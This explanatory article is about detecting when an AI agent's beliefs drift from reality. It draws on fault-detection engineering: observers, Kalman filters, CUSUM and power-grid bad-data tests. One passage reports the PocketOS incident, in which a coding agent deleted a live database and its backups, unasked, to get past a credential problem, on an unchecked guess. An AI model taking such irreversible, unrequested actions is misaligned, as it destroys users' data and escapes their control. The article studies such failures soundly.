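# Detecting when an AI agent's beliefs about its environment have drifted from reality

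## What it means for an agent's belief to be wrong

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer, editing files or sending payments. It chooses each action based on the results so far. The best-known agents of 2026 run on large language models, which take in and produce text. Everything an agent does depends on its picture of its surroundings, such as which files exist, who owns an account, and whether a system is a test copy or the real thing. If that picture is wrong, the agent can do a lot of damage through actions that would be sensible if the picture were right.

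Control engineers faced this problem before language models existed. An autopilot also acts on estimates of things it cannot measure directly, and engineers use fault detection methods to notice when an estimate is wrong. Many of these methods compare a sensor's reading with the value a mathematical model predicts. How much of this applies to a language-model agent depends first on what a "belief" is in such an agent and where it could be found.

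### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own computer, works. The program around the model first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a note on which folders it may write to, the current working folder, and the user's request. The model responds with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running the command that lists a folder. It may write out some reasoning first. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the full prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a message to the user instead of requesting another tool call.

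The program usually adds to this text rather than correcting it. When the working folder changes midway, Codex appends a new message with the new folder and leaves the old message in place, because reusing an unchanged beginning makes each call cheaper. A folder listing from the third step can therefore still be in the prompt at the eightieth, even if the folder has changed since. When the text passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute, and the agent works from that. In an early version, the model wrote the substitute as a summary, but it now includes an encrypted item that users cannot read.

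### A payment to a stranger

*When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) gives an everyday example. A user asks an assistant agent to pay a friend back for dinner and supplies the friend's phone number. The agent looks up the number in the contacts app, finds the friend's payment account, sends the money and saves the account in its memory. Later the number passes to another person in the contacts database, and no message announces the change. When the user makes the same request again, the agent finds the saved account, skips the lookup and pays a stranger.

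The *environment state* is the set of facts about the agent's surroundings that matter to its task, whether or not the agent can see them. In this example, the relevant fact is whose number it is. An *observation* is what the agent receives from the environment, here the result of the first lookup. A *belief* is the value the agent treats as true for some part of the environment state when it acts, here that the number belongs to the friend. *Belief drift* is a gap between belief and environment state that opens or persists while the agent works. In this example, the gap opened when the number changed hands, while the agent was idle and well before any money went to the wrong person.

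"Belief" here refers only to measured behaviour and internal representations, as in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and implies nothing about an inner life. Belief drift also differs from goal drift, which *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) describes as an agent wandering off its objective over hundreds or thousands of steps. The paying agent kept to its objective, so its case was not one of goal drift.

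When an environment changes silently, an agent with memory can do worse than one without. Ren and Zhang ran agents six times on each of 700 tasks in simulated everyday apps and, in one arm, altered the database after the third run. The accuracy of agents with ordinary memory fell from 0.834 to 0.184. An agent with no memory, which had to work everything out afresh, scored 0.689 after the change. The agents with memory also took 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target, compared with one for the agents without memory.

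Reading the agent's reasoning would not have helped much. The saved note accurately recorded what the agent had observed and matched the request. *State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents* (2026) defines drift as a lasting divergence between an agent's textual picture and the true state. It explains that an argument is coherent relative to its premises, so an agent can reason flawlessly from a false premise until someone checks that premise against the world.

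### Where the belief is

A conventional controller stores its estimate as a named variable, so an investigator can read it without having to interpret anything. When the European lander Schiaparelli descended towards Mars on 19 October 2016, its computer kept a running estimate of altitude in such a variable. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) reports that the estimate went below ground level while the craft was still about 3.7 kilometres up. The computer released the parachute, fired the thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30 and switched on the systems meant for use on the surface. The craft hit the ground at an estimated 540 kilometres per hour.

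A language-model agent has no variable that stores a fact such as who owns a phone number. The nearest equivalent is its context, which is all the text in the current prompt. But the context can contain two values for the same fact, like the two working-folder messages in Codex, and no line in it shows which one the model will act on.

Some agents keep notes or a memory outside the prompt. *EvoBelief* (2026) keeps one record of the current situation, which it clears at the end of each episode, and another of how the environment responds to actions, which it retains. Written entries are the closest equivalent to the controller's named number because a program can compare each entry with the fact it describes, though this comparison doesn't show whether the model relies on the entry.

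A belief may also be readable from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers train a small classifier, called an *activation probe*, to read a proposition from them. Okcu and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a small grid with a key and a locked door. Before the model began to reason, their probes correctly identified whether it held the key in every test case. This shows that the activations contained the information, but not that the model used it.

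Sometimes an agent's action is the only evidence of what it believes. A payment to an account implies a belief about whose account it is, though the agent may never have put that belief into words. An observer can also ask about a belief directly. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) appends yes-or-no questions to an agent's history, such as whether the key is in the box, and compares the model's scores for the two answers. This measures a *stated belief*, which may differ from the one that drives the agent's actions.

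### Four ways to end up wrong

Some wrong beliefs were never true. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the service. To get past a credential problem, it deleted a storage volume, which erased the live data and the backups. When the founder asked for an explanation, the agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. The agent stated this belief after the event. The deletion is consistent with it, but equally consistent with the model never having represented the deletion's scope at all. Invented facts of this kind are common enough that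 *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on office software, gives them their own error label ("the file was created" when it was not), distinct from losing track of facts that do exist.

The belief about the phone number was true and went stale. Nothing the agent received contradicted it.

Other beliefs go wrong during updating, when the agent receives evidence but ignores it or draws the wrong conclusion from it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios that fall between this origin and the last. In one, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, reports a broken leg. The second message does not mention cycling, but it makes a plan to commute by bicycle useless. The best model tested answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, and models often retrieved the newer message but still acted on the older one. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*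 (2026) calls this a failure to maintain a fact rather than to acquire it, which better retrieval will not fix.

Finally, the observation itself may be false. *ToolGate* (2026) studied agents that use tools to answer questions about images, and recorded the model's answer just before and after each tool call. When the model had been right and the tool's output was wrong, the model changed to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). This figure is rough, because another AI model judged which outputs were wrong, and two rounds of judging disagreed on at least one label in 35% of the cases.

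Safety engineers arrived at nearly the same list. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a manual for finding hazards in systems such as aircraft, calls a controller's internal beliefs its "process model". It lists four reasons a process model may not match reality: the controller receives incorrect information; it receives correct information but misreads or ignores it; the information arrives late or never; or no source for the information exists. All four concern feedback, so the list has no separate entry for a bad guess. But the manual also warns about controllers that assume a default value when feedback doesn't arrive, which looks a lot like what happened in the PocketOS deletion.

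An error from one origin can also cause an error from another. Schiaparelli spun faster than its rotation sensor could measure, and the sensor stayed at its maximum reading for about one second, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress*. From this false observation, the computer calculated a badly wrong orientation. It then combined that orientation with correct radar altimeter measurements and got a false altitude.

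### False beliefs and bad decisions

An agent can also know the facts and choose badly. The *STPA Handbook* distinguishes this from acting on a false belief, using examples from aircraft brakes. An automatic braking unit may fail to brake on landing because the measured wheel speed briefly reaches zero during anti-skid operation and the unit wrongly believes the aircraft has stopped. In another example, the crew receives a correct fault warning but leaves the faulty unit on because the operating procedures do not tell them to switch it off, so better information would not have changed the outcome.

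Language models also fail in the second way. Okcu and colleagues found three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. These cases are only illustrations, but in the same experiment, the model's preferred move switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times during its reasoning. In 66 of those switches, it still answered all six questions about the current state correctly. Even a perfect check on beliefs would have found no errors in those 66 cases.

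One way to tell whether a failure came from a false belief or a bad decision is to ask whether the action would have been right if the belief had been true. If the number had still been the friend's, the payment would have been right, so the fault was in the belief. If the PocketOS volume had held only staging data, the agent would still have destroyed it without being asked. That failure involved both a false belief and a bad decision, so correcting the belief would have fixed only part of it.

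### Comparing, and when to raise an alarm

Suppose a ship's navigator uses speed and heading to predict the direction of a lighthouse at noon, then measures the direction at that time. The difference between the measured and predicted directions is the *residual*. It stays near zero while the navigator's estimate of the ship's position is right, and it grows if a current has been pushing the ship sideways.

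The residual is never exactly zero, because the deck rolls and compasses are imperfect, so the navigator needs a *threshold* below which to ignore it. If the threshold is low, rolling alone will sometimes set off an alarm. The *false-alarm rate* is how often a check raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. If the threshold is high, the current acts for longer before anyone notices. The *detection delay* is the time from the start of a fault to the alarm, measured in steps for an agent. Moving the threshold improves one but worsens the other, so reducing both requires a better prediction or a better measurement.

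Most of an agent's beliefs, such as who holds an account, are not quantities, so their error can't be measured by subtraction. A program can still test whether two values are the same. Ren and Zhang store with each note a few read-only queries and the answers they returned at the time. Before the agent reuses the note, a program reruns the queries and suspends the note if any answer has changed. The check caught all 537 notes that database changes had invalidated, and it raised no false alarms in 3,271 trials in which only irrelevant records had changed. Accuracy after a silent change was 0.706. For a question about the largest item in a long list, a reduced version of the check rereads only the top few values, so it misses an item that rises to the top from further down.

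The comparison worked because the queries reached the live database. Any check on an agent needs information that the agent lacks, or has but does not use. Schiaparelli already had that information on board. Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing* puts the error in orientation at around 165 degrees, which would have the craft hanging nearly upside down beneath its parachute. That is physically impossible, so a line of code checking for it could have exposed the error. The paying agent had no such fact to check against. Its records all agreed with one another, and only an *environment check*, an action taken just to learn a current value, could have revealed that the number now belonged to another person.

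## A water tank: how observers and residuals expose a wrong estimate

In a water tank, anyone can work out by hand when a check will notice a wrong estimate and when it won't. Let x(k) be the true water level in centimetres at step k. A pump adds a known amount u(k) during each step, so the level follows

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k)

A gauge gives a reading y(k) of the level. A controller runs the pump using an estimate of the level, written x̂(k) and pronounced "x-hat". The level is the environment state, the reading is the observation, and the estimate is the belief.

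### Correcting a simulation

The controller could ignore the gauge, start from a guess and add up the inflows. If the guess is 10 cm too high, the estimate stays 10 cm too high, because the real level and the simulated one rise by the same amounts. Course notes from Purdue University call such an uncorrected simulation an open-loop observer and describe it as impractical, because the designer can't control how fast the error shrinks, and it may not shrink at all.

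The usual remedy is an *observer*, a model that runs alongside a system, estimates its hidden state and corrects itself from measurements. For the tank it is

x̂(k+1) = x̂(k) + u(k) + L(y(k) − x̂(k))

The term in brackets is the residual r(k), the reading minus the estimate. The gain L sets what fraction of the residual the observer adds to its estimate at each step. This design goes back to the engineer David Luenberger. His paper "An introduction to observers" set out a framework that is still standard in teaching and practice, according to IEEE.

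Let e(k) = x(k) − x̂(k) be the error of the estimate. If the gauge is accurate, y(k) equals x(k), and subtracting the observer's equation from the tank's gives

e(k+1) = (1 − L) e(k)

With L = 0.5, an error of 10 cm falls to 5 cm, then 2.5, then 1.25. With L = 0.9, it falls to 1 cm and then 0.1. A larger gain reduces the error faster, but real gauges jitter, and at L = 1 the observer copies all the jitter of the last reading into its estimate. IEEE gives a common design rule that the observer's error should die out three to five times faster than the slowest part of the controlled system. That rule is meant to give the controller a good estimate quickly and does not account for faults.

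Now let the tank leak d centimetres per step, and let the gauge read b centimetres too high. The same subtraction gives

e(k+1) = (1 − L) e(k) − d − L b

and the residual is r(k) = e(k) + b. These two lines are enough to work out both faults below.

### A leak

Suppose the estimate is exact when a leak of 1 cm per step begins, and the observer's model does not include leaks. With L = 0.5, the residual goes 0, −1, −1.5, −1.75, −1.88 and settles at −2 cm. It stops there because the observer subtracts half of 2 cm, or 1 cm, from its estimate at each step, which offsets the leak. In general, for a leak of d cm per step, the residual settles at −d/L.

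With L = 0.9 the residual settles at about −1.1 cm, so an observer that corrects faster shows the fault less. An alarm threshold of 1.5 cm would catch the leak with the slower observer but never with the faster one. The faster observer has the better estimate, 1.1 cm too high instead of 2 cm. But with an accurate gauge the residual is the error of the estimate, so reducing the error also reduces the residual that would reveal the leak. A very small gain produces a larger residual, but more slowly. With L = 0.1 the residual eventually reaches −10 cm, but after ten steps it is only at −6.5 cm, and the controller has been working with that error all along.

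Nothing stops an engineer from running two observers, a fast one for the controller and a slow one to watch for faults.

### A gauge that reads high

Now suppose the tank has no fault, but the gauge suddenly starts to read 4 cm too high. With L = 0.5, the residual is 4 cm at the first bad reading and then halves at each step, so it is below 0.02 cm eight steps later. Meanwhile the observer's estimate climbs toward the faulty reading until it is also 4 cm too high, and it stays there. A controller set to hold the level at 100 cm would hold it at 96, with the gauge and the estimate both showing 100.

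The reason becomes clear when the residual has its own equation. Substituting e(k) = r(k) − b(k) into the error equation gives

r(k+1) = (1 − L) r(k) − d + (b(k+1) − b(k))

The leak adds to the residual at every step, but a constant gauge error adds to it only once, when it appears, because the residual depends only on *changes* in the gauge error. The observer then shrinks the effect of that error, and a larger gain shrinks it faster. With L = 0.9, the residual goes from 4 to 0.4 to 0.04.

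This causes two problems. If the gauge error rises by 0.1 cm per step for forty steps, the residual never exceeds 0.2 cm, though the estimate ends up wrong by almost the same 4 cm. And a gauge that drifts down by 1 cm per step produces the same residuals as the leak, so no processing of these residuals can distinguish the two, even though the tank is emptying only when there is a leak.

The same thing can happen in an aircraft. *A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control System*, a status report to NASA by Bueno, Chow and colleagues on work done in 1975, calculates how faults would show up in the residuals for a simplified model of the F-8 jet. A constant error in the sensor for angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) began to fade from the residuals as soon as it appeared. A constant error in the sensor for pitch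 rate (the speed at which the nose rises or falls) left a lasting trace. So the fading depends on the sensor as well as on the gain.

A second gauge settles the matter in the tank. If gauge 1 reads 4 cm high and gauge 2 is accurate, then

y₁ − y₂ = (x + 4) − x = 4

at every step, whatever the level, the inflow or the gain. Engineers call a second route to the same fact *redundancy*. The route can be another sensor or a known relation between measurements. Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1983), in *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems*, go as far as to say that all failure detection rests on it, openly or not. The leak fits this claim even with a single gauge, because each reading should equal the last one plus the inflow, and a leak breaks that relation at every step. A constant gauge error breaks it only once.

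The 4 cm difference between the gauges does not show which one is wrong. If both read 4 cm high, perhaps because someone calibrated them against the same misplaced mark, the difference is zero, just as it is when both are correct.

### What the readings can and cannot determine

A system is *observable* if you can work out its state from its known inputs and its readings over time. Rudolf Kálmán, who also invented the filter described below, introduced the idea. To find out whether a check could ever identify a fault, an engineer can treat the fault as another unknown and see whether there are enough equations to solve for it.

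For the leak, the unknowns are the starting level x(0) and the leak d. Two readings give

y(0) = x(0)
y(1) = x(0) + u(0) − d

The gauge reading gives the level, and the shortfall in the next one gives the leak. For the gauge error, the unknowns are x(0) and b:

y(0) = x(0) + b
y(1) = x(0) + b + u(0)

The second equation is the first with a known number added, and the same will be true of every later equation. A tank at 100 cm with an accurate gauge and a tank at 96 cm with a gauge that reads 4 cm high will always produce identical readings. Someone who switches on the observer after the gauge has gone wrong will therefore never learn of the error from that gauge. The earlier example produced a residual of 4 cm because the observer was already running when the gauge went wrong.

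An accurate second gauge supplies the missing equation. If either gauge might be off, there are three unknowns but still only two independent equations, so the difference between the readings shows that the gauges disagree but not which one is right.

The tank's physics can supply one too. Suppose a tenth of the water runs out through an open drain at each step. A tank at 96 cm loses 9.6 cm per step while a tank at 100 cm loses 10, so if the gauge reads 100 when the level is 96, its readings soon fail to match how the water drains. If the observer's model includes the drain and L = 0.5, the residual now settles at 0.67 cm instead of zero, which is a weak but lasting signal of the 4 cm error.

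### Telling a fault from noise

So far, any nonzero residual has meant a fault or a bad starting guess. Noise also makes the residual nonzero, so a threshold is necessary. An engineer who knows the size of the noise can calculate one.

Suppose the gauge's random error has a variance of 0.5 cm² (a typical error of about 0.7 cm) and the pump's delivery varies from step to step with a variance of 0.25 cm². Kalman (1960), in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, showed how to calculate the best gain from such figures. Write R for the gauge's variance, Q for the pump's and P for the variance of the error in the predicted level. The best gain is P/(P + R), and P settles where

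P = PR/(P + R) + Q

With these numbers, P = 0.5 solves the equation and the gain is 0.5, so the observer used above is the Kalman filter for this tank.

The residual of a Kalman filter is called the *innovation* because it is the part of a new measurement that past data did not predict. When the model is right, innovations average zero, one innovation does not help to predict the next, and their variance is known in advance to be S = P + R, which is exactly 1 cm² here. An engineer can divide each squared innovation by S and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution, which describes the square of a standard bell-curve variable. If the model is right, the result exceeds 6.63 by chance in 1% of steps. With the alarm set at that threshold, it goes off for this tank whenever the innovation is larger than about 2.6 cm in either direction.

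At the one per cent level, a test at every step gives a false alarm about once in a hundred steps. Raising the threshold to 10.83 cuts that to once in a thousand but makes real faults harder to catch.

When the gauge jumps by 4 cm, the first innovation is centred on 4 and has a 92% chance of crossing the 6.63 threshold. The chance falls to 28% at the next reading and 6% at the one after, and it soon returns to the 1% of a healthy tank. The leak of 1 cm per step never gives such a strong signal, but once its innovations have settled around −2, it has a 28% chance of raising the alarm at each step.

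Willsky (1984), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, gives a way to measure this difference by squaring the fault's contribution to each innovation, dividing by the variance and adding up the results. For the gauge error, the sum is 16 + 4 + 1 + 0.25 and so on, which approaches about 21.3. The first bad reading contributes three quarters of that total, so waiting longer hardly helps. For the leak, each further step adds about 4, so the sum grows without limit.

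### Adding up small shifts

If the leak is half as large, at 0.5 cm per step, the innovations settle around −1, which is no larger than the ordinary noise. The chi-squared test then has only about a 6% chance of detecting the leak at each step, so detection takes about 17 steps on average.

The test wastes information, because it judges each innovation alone and forgets it. A run of innovations that all lean the same way is suspicious even if none of them is large. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed a running total for this purpose, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. To watch for a falling level, an engineer computes

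C(k) = max(0, C(k−1) − ν(k) − 0.5)

where ν(k) is the innovation in units of its standard deviation, and raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit, here 5. The 0.5 is an allowance, usually half the shift that one wants to catch. In a healthy tank the allowance keeps pulling the sum back to zero. With the half-centimetre leak the sum gains about 0.5 per step.

Here is how nine steps after the start of such a leak might look:

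| Step | Innovation | Squared (alarm above 6.63) | CUSUM (alarm above 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| 2 | −1.7 | 2.89 | 1.2 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| 4 | −2.1 | 4.41 | 2.4 |
| 5 | −0.7 | 0.49 | 2.6 |
| 6 | −1.6 | 2.56 | 3.7 |
| 7 | −0.3 | 0.09 | 3.5 |
| 8 | −1.9 | 3.61 | 4.9 |
| 9 | −1.3 | 1.69 | 5.7 |

No single innovation is large enough to cross the chi-squared threshold. The CUSUM raises an alarm at step 9, by which time the tank has lost 4.5 cm of water.

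This run is typical. With these settings, the CUSUM takes about 10 steps on average to catch this leak and gives a false alarm about once in 930 steps in a healthy tank. The chi-squared test at 1% takes 17 steps and gives one false alarm in 100. It makes sense to run both, because the chi-squared test can react to a single reading and so does better on large sudden faults. The CUSUM can also run over any other stream of scores, including ones that a monitor computes from an AI agent's logs.

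The CUSUM, however, detects the biased gauge only temporarily. Ignoring noise, a matching sum for upward shifts runs 3.5, 5.0, 5.5, 5.5, 5.25 after the 4 cm jump, so it raises an alarm at the third bad reading. About sixteen steps after the jump, the sum is back at zero but the gauge is still 4 cm off, so an operator would be wrong to assume that a cleared alarm means the problem is solved.

### Finding the part that failed

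An alarm shows only that the readings and the model disagree. To find out which part is at fault, engineers run several observers side by side, each built on a different assumption about which parts still work. Willsky calls this a bank of filters and cites an early example, a 1975 scheme by Clark and colleagues for detecting faulty instruments. The control engineer Paul Frank later developed a version in which each observer uses every sensor except one.

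Give the tank three gauges and three observers of Frank's kind. Each observer ignores one gauge, corrects itself from the average of the other two with L = 0.5, and reports a residual for each gauge it uses. Without noise, the residuals settle at these values, in centimetres:

| Fault | Ignores gauge 1 (uses 2 and 3) | Ignores gauge 2 (uses 1 and 3) | Ignores gauge 3 (uses 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
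| None | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Gauge 1 reads 4 cm high | 0, 0 | 2, −2 | 2, −2 |
| Gauge 2 reads 4 cm high | 2, −2 | 0, 0 | −2, 2 |
| Gauge 3 reads 4 cm high | −2, 2 | −2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Leak of 1 cm per step | −2, −2 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Each fault produces its own pattern of residuals. If a gauge fails, the residual stays near zero only for the observer that doesn't use that gauge. A leak changes the residuals of all three observers in the same way.

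The patterns rely on only one thing failing at a time. If gauges 1 and 2 both read 4 cm high, the observer that uses those two has residuals of zero and the other two observers do not, so the bank identifies gauge 3, the only accurate one, as faulty. In systems with many sensors, such as a power grid, whole families of errors leave every residual unchanged.

The filters in a bank can also differ in the fault they assume instead of the sensor they use. One Kalman filter assumes a sound tank, another assumes a leak of 1 cm per step, and others assume other faults. After each reading, a program uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each assumption in proportion to how well its filter predicted the reading. In this tank, once a leak has begun and the filters have settled, each reading multiplies the odds in favour of the leak by about 7 on average. If the leak's probability was one in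 a thousand, it takes three or four such readings to reach even odds.

A long run of normal readings can delay the detection of a later leak, a problem Willsky describes from practice. In a healthy tank, each reading multiplies the odds against a leak by the same factor of 7. After a hundred uneventful steps, the leak's probability is far below 10⁻⁸⁰, and a real leak would then need about another hundred steps to bring it back up. Rounding in the computer can even turn the probability into an exact zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise. Willsky's remedy is a floor, somewhere between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵, below which no probability may fall.

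Another difficulty is that nobody knows when a fault will begin. In principle, each possible starting time needs its own filter. With one normal model, three fault models and a hundred steps, that makes 301 possible histories, even if only one change can happen. Willsky describes an alternative, the generalised likelihood ratio, which needs only one Kalman filter that assumes nothing is wrong. It works because each fault leaves a characteristic shape in the innovations. For the tank, a leak produces −1, −1.5, −1.75 and so on towards −2, while a gauge error produces 4, 2, 1, 0.5. A program compares the recent innovations with each shape at each possible starting time, and the best match gives the fault's type, starting time and size. This makes good use of a gauge error's brief trace, provided those innovations are still in the program's window.

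Bueno and colleagues tested this method on their F-8 model. Raising the alarm threshold from 5 to 10 removed most of the false alarms and hardly delayed the detection of large faults, but it worsened the detection of small ones. At a threshold of 14, with a 30-step window, a constant sensor error of one tenth of the sensor's noise became very hard to detect. The delay figures come from only two simulated runs per setting, so they indicate the direction of the trade-off better than its size.

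### When the assumptions weaken

The tank made all of this easy by meeting four conditions.

The level is a number, unlike the owner of a phone number, so an observer can subtract, average and take half of a difference.

The check assumes that the dynamics are known. If the pump delivers 1 cm per step less than the model assumes, the residuals are identical to those of a leak. The check therefore detects a mismatch between the model and the tank, which may be due to an error in the model.

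The chi-squared test assumes the noise variance is known. If the innovations have a variance of 2 cm² instead of the assumed 1 cm², the test gives false alarms in about 7% of steps instead of 1%.

Finally, the method assumes that the readings depend on the level. If the gauge is stuck at 100 cm, a residual appears while the pump is running, because the model predicts a rising level. With the pump off, the stuck reading matches the model's prediction, and a leak could empty the tank without changing the residual.

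Engineers have worked on relaxing these conditions for decades. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975), also by Willsky, focuses on linear systems but notes that the basic concepts also apply to other systems. Two papers from 2026 show how far engineers can relax the conditions when the noise or the dynamics are uncertain.

*Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables Using Distributed Deformation Sensing* (Fioravanti, Mazzá and colleagues, 2026) applies the innovation test to a seabed cable that an anchor or a saboteur might disturb. The paper models a 1,000-metre stretch of cable with a wave equation, divides it into 40 points and uses a Kalman filter to estimate how far each point has moved and how fast, from ten strain measurements. The test averages the innovation over a sliding window, which shrinks random noise but leaves a steady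 push intact, so it serves much the same purpose as the CUSUM. In the simulation, a force pressed on the middle of the cable for five seconds, and the test value rose clearly above the threshold of 25. It rose again after the force had gone, while the cable was still swinging.

Under the chi-squared distribution, the test statistic exceeds 25 by chance in about 0.5% of tests. The simulated filter takes 50 measurements a second, so even if its assumptions held perfectly, about 15 tests a minute would cross the threshold, probably in bunches because neighbouring windows overlap. Real sea conditions are unlikely to meet those assumptions. Waves and currents can push the cable in one direction for a while, which makes successive innovations resemble each other. For such conditions, Fioravanti and colleagues advise setting the threshold from data recorded in normal operation, but they did not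 try this themselves and simulated only the kind of noise that the filter assumes.

Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, give up known dynamics as well. Their system monitors a robotic crane through external cameras, because old machines in ports and power plants may lack suitable sensors, or their operators may not let anyone connect to them. Two neural networks replace the tank's equation. A *dynamics estimator* uses the last 64 time steps (3.2 seconds) of crane positions and operator commands to estimate how the crane is currently behaving, including how strong each motor is. A *world model*, a learned simulator, uses that estimate, the same history and the current command to predict the next position and the uncertainty of that prediction.

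Beddow and colleagues trained both networks entirely in simulation. They varied the strength of the simulated motors between 50% and 150% of the real motors' strength, and the load between 0.1 and 2 kg, so that the networks would not depend on exact knowledge of this crane. They also added realistic sensor faults to the training data, such as spikes, repeated readings and offsets.

The system runs two checks, and either can raise an alarm. The first divides the world model's recent prediction errors by the predicted uncertainty, much as the innovation test divides by S, and compares the results with those from fault-free runs. The second compares the estimated dynamics with their fault-free values. Both thresholds come from normal operation, so no one has to know the noise distribution in advance.

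For the test, five people operated a real crane for 240 runs. In 80 runs nothing went wrong, in 40 something struck the load or its cable, and in 120 one of the three motors slowed down or stopped. Beddow and colleagues left out runs in which the cameras lost sight of the crane, so the results are evidence about faults in the crane but provide little about faults in the sensors.

Each method's score is its average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults the method catches, across all threshold settings. Random alarms score 0.17.

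| Method | Precise motion tracking | Ordinary cameras |
|---|---|---|
| AWARE | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Best rival, another learned world model | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Physics simulator fitted to the crane | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Language model given text descriptions of the movements | 0.47 | 0.24 |

AWARE's advantage over its best rival is small when measurements are good and larger when they are noisy. Noise makes prediction errors alone unreliable but affects the estimated dynamics less. With ordinary cameras, AWARE also identified the weakened motor in 88% of cases, though its estimates took about four seconds to settle after a fault began.

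Each alarm catches faults that the other tends to miss. The estimated dynamics were good at revealing a motor that had slowed to 75% or 50%, which is within the range of the training simulations. They revealed a stopped motor less often than one running at 25%, although a stopped motor is the more serious fault. Prediction errors caught more cases as the motor got worse, and they were much better at revealing brief blows to the load. Because the system learns what is normal, a harmless change can look like a fault. Beddow and colleagues expect false alarms if a machine moves to new conditions, such as a mobile robot that drives onto different terrain.

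The tank's problem with fast correction also arises with the crane. The world model can use either the latest estimate of the crane's dynamics or the values from normal operation. The latest estimate improves its predictions but also lets it adjust to a failing motor. In a version of AWARE that relied on prediction errors alone, the model using the latest estimate scored 0.81 with precise tracking and 0.50 with cameras, while the model using the normal values scored 0.90 and 0.59.

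## The power grid: checking sensors, and errors no check can see

The observer in the water tank example checked each gauge reading against earlier ones. A power grid's control centre can also check a reading against others taken at the same moment, because it has more meters than unknowns to solve for. *Sensor validation* is the engineering term for testing whether to trust a measurement before using it. In a grid, the mathematics is simple enough to prove which errors such a test can never find.

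### Estimating the state

A grid is a network of power lines that meet at *buses*, the junctions where generators and customers also connect. Its state is the voltage at every bus. Each voltage has a size and an *angle*, which is how far its cycle is ahead of or behind the cycle at a reference bus. Power flows along a line mainly because the angles at its two ends differ. Meters measure the power flowing along lines and entering or leaving at buses, and the control centre estimates the state from these readings. Operators use the estimate to judge, for example, whether the grid could survive the loss of a line.

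A common simplification, the DC model, treats the voltage sizes as known and the relation between angles and readings as linear:

z = Hx + e

Here z lists the m readings, x the n unknown angles, and e the meters' random errors. Each row of the matrix H describes how one reading depends on the unknown angles. Engineers calculate H from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines.

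With more readings than unknowns, there is usually no x that fits every reading exactly. The estimator picks the x̂ with the smallest sum of squared mismatches, after dividing each square by the variance of that meter's noise so that accurate meters count for more. The formula for this weighted least-squares estimate is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W is a diagonal matrix containing one over each meter's variance. The residual is now a list, r = z − Hx̂, with one entry for each meter.

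Suppose three equally accurate meters measure the same quantity and read 10, 10 and 13. H is then a column of three ones, and the formula reduces to the average, 11. The residuals are −1, −1 and +2. The third meter has the largest residual, but it is only 2 because the meter's own reading raised the estimate.

### Detecting a bad reading and finding the meter

The chi-squared test from the tank also works on a whole set of residuals at once. It divides each squared residual by its meter's variance and adds the results to get J. If the meters have only their normal noise, J follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, the number of readings beyond those needed to fix the unknowns. Suppose each of the three meters has a typical error of 0.5, so its variance is 0.25. Then J = (1 + 1 + 4)/0.25 = 24. With two degrees of freedom, normal noise pushes J above 9.21 in only 1%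 of cases, so a J of 24 raises an alarm. Xiao and Weng (2026) describe this as the most widely deployed test of its kind in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*.

To find the bad meter, engineers use the largest-normalised-residual test. Raw residuals are hard to compare, because a meter with few others to check it has a strong pull on the estimate, which keeps its own residual small. The test therefore divides each residual by the spread that normal noise would give it. Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010), in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, derive that spread from the relation

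r = Se, with S = I − H(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ

for meters of equal accuracy. In the three-meter case, S has 2/3 on its diagonal and −1/3 everywhere else, so an error of 3 in the third meter produces exactly the residuals −1, −1 and +2. Each residual has a spread of 0.5 × √(2/3), or about 0.41, and the normalised residuals are −2.4, −2.4 and +4.9. With a threshold of 3, only the third meter is over the limit.

The program then drops that reading and estimates again, repeating until no normalised residual is over the threshold. The other two readings give an estimate of 10 with zero residuals. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) also describes the alternative of keeping the reading but subtracting its estimated error. Here that error is the residual divided by the diagonal entry of S, or 2 ÷ (2/3) = 3, which corrects the 13 to 10.

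The true state x does not appear in r = Se, so a swing in demand does not disturb the test. Unlike in the tank, the effect of a constant error does not fade, because the estimator starts afresh with each set of readings. A meter that always reads 3 too high adds the same amount to the residual every time.

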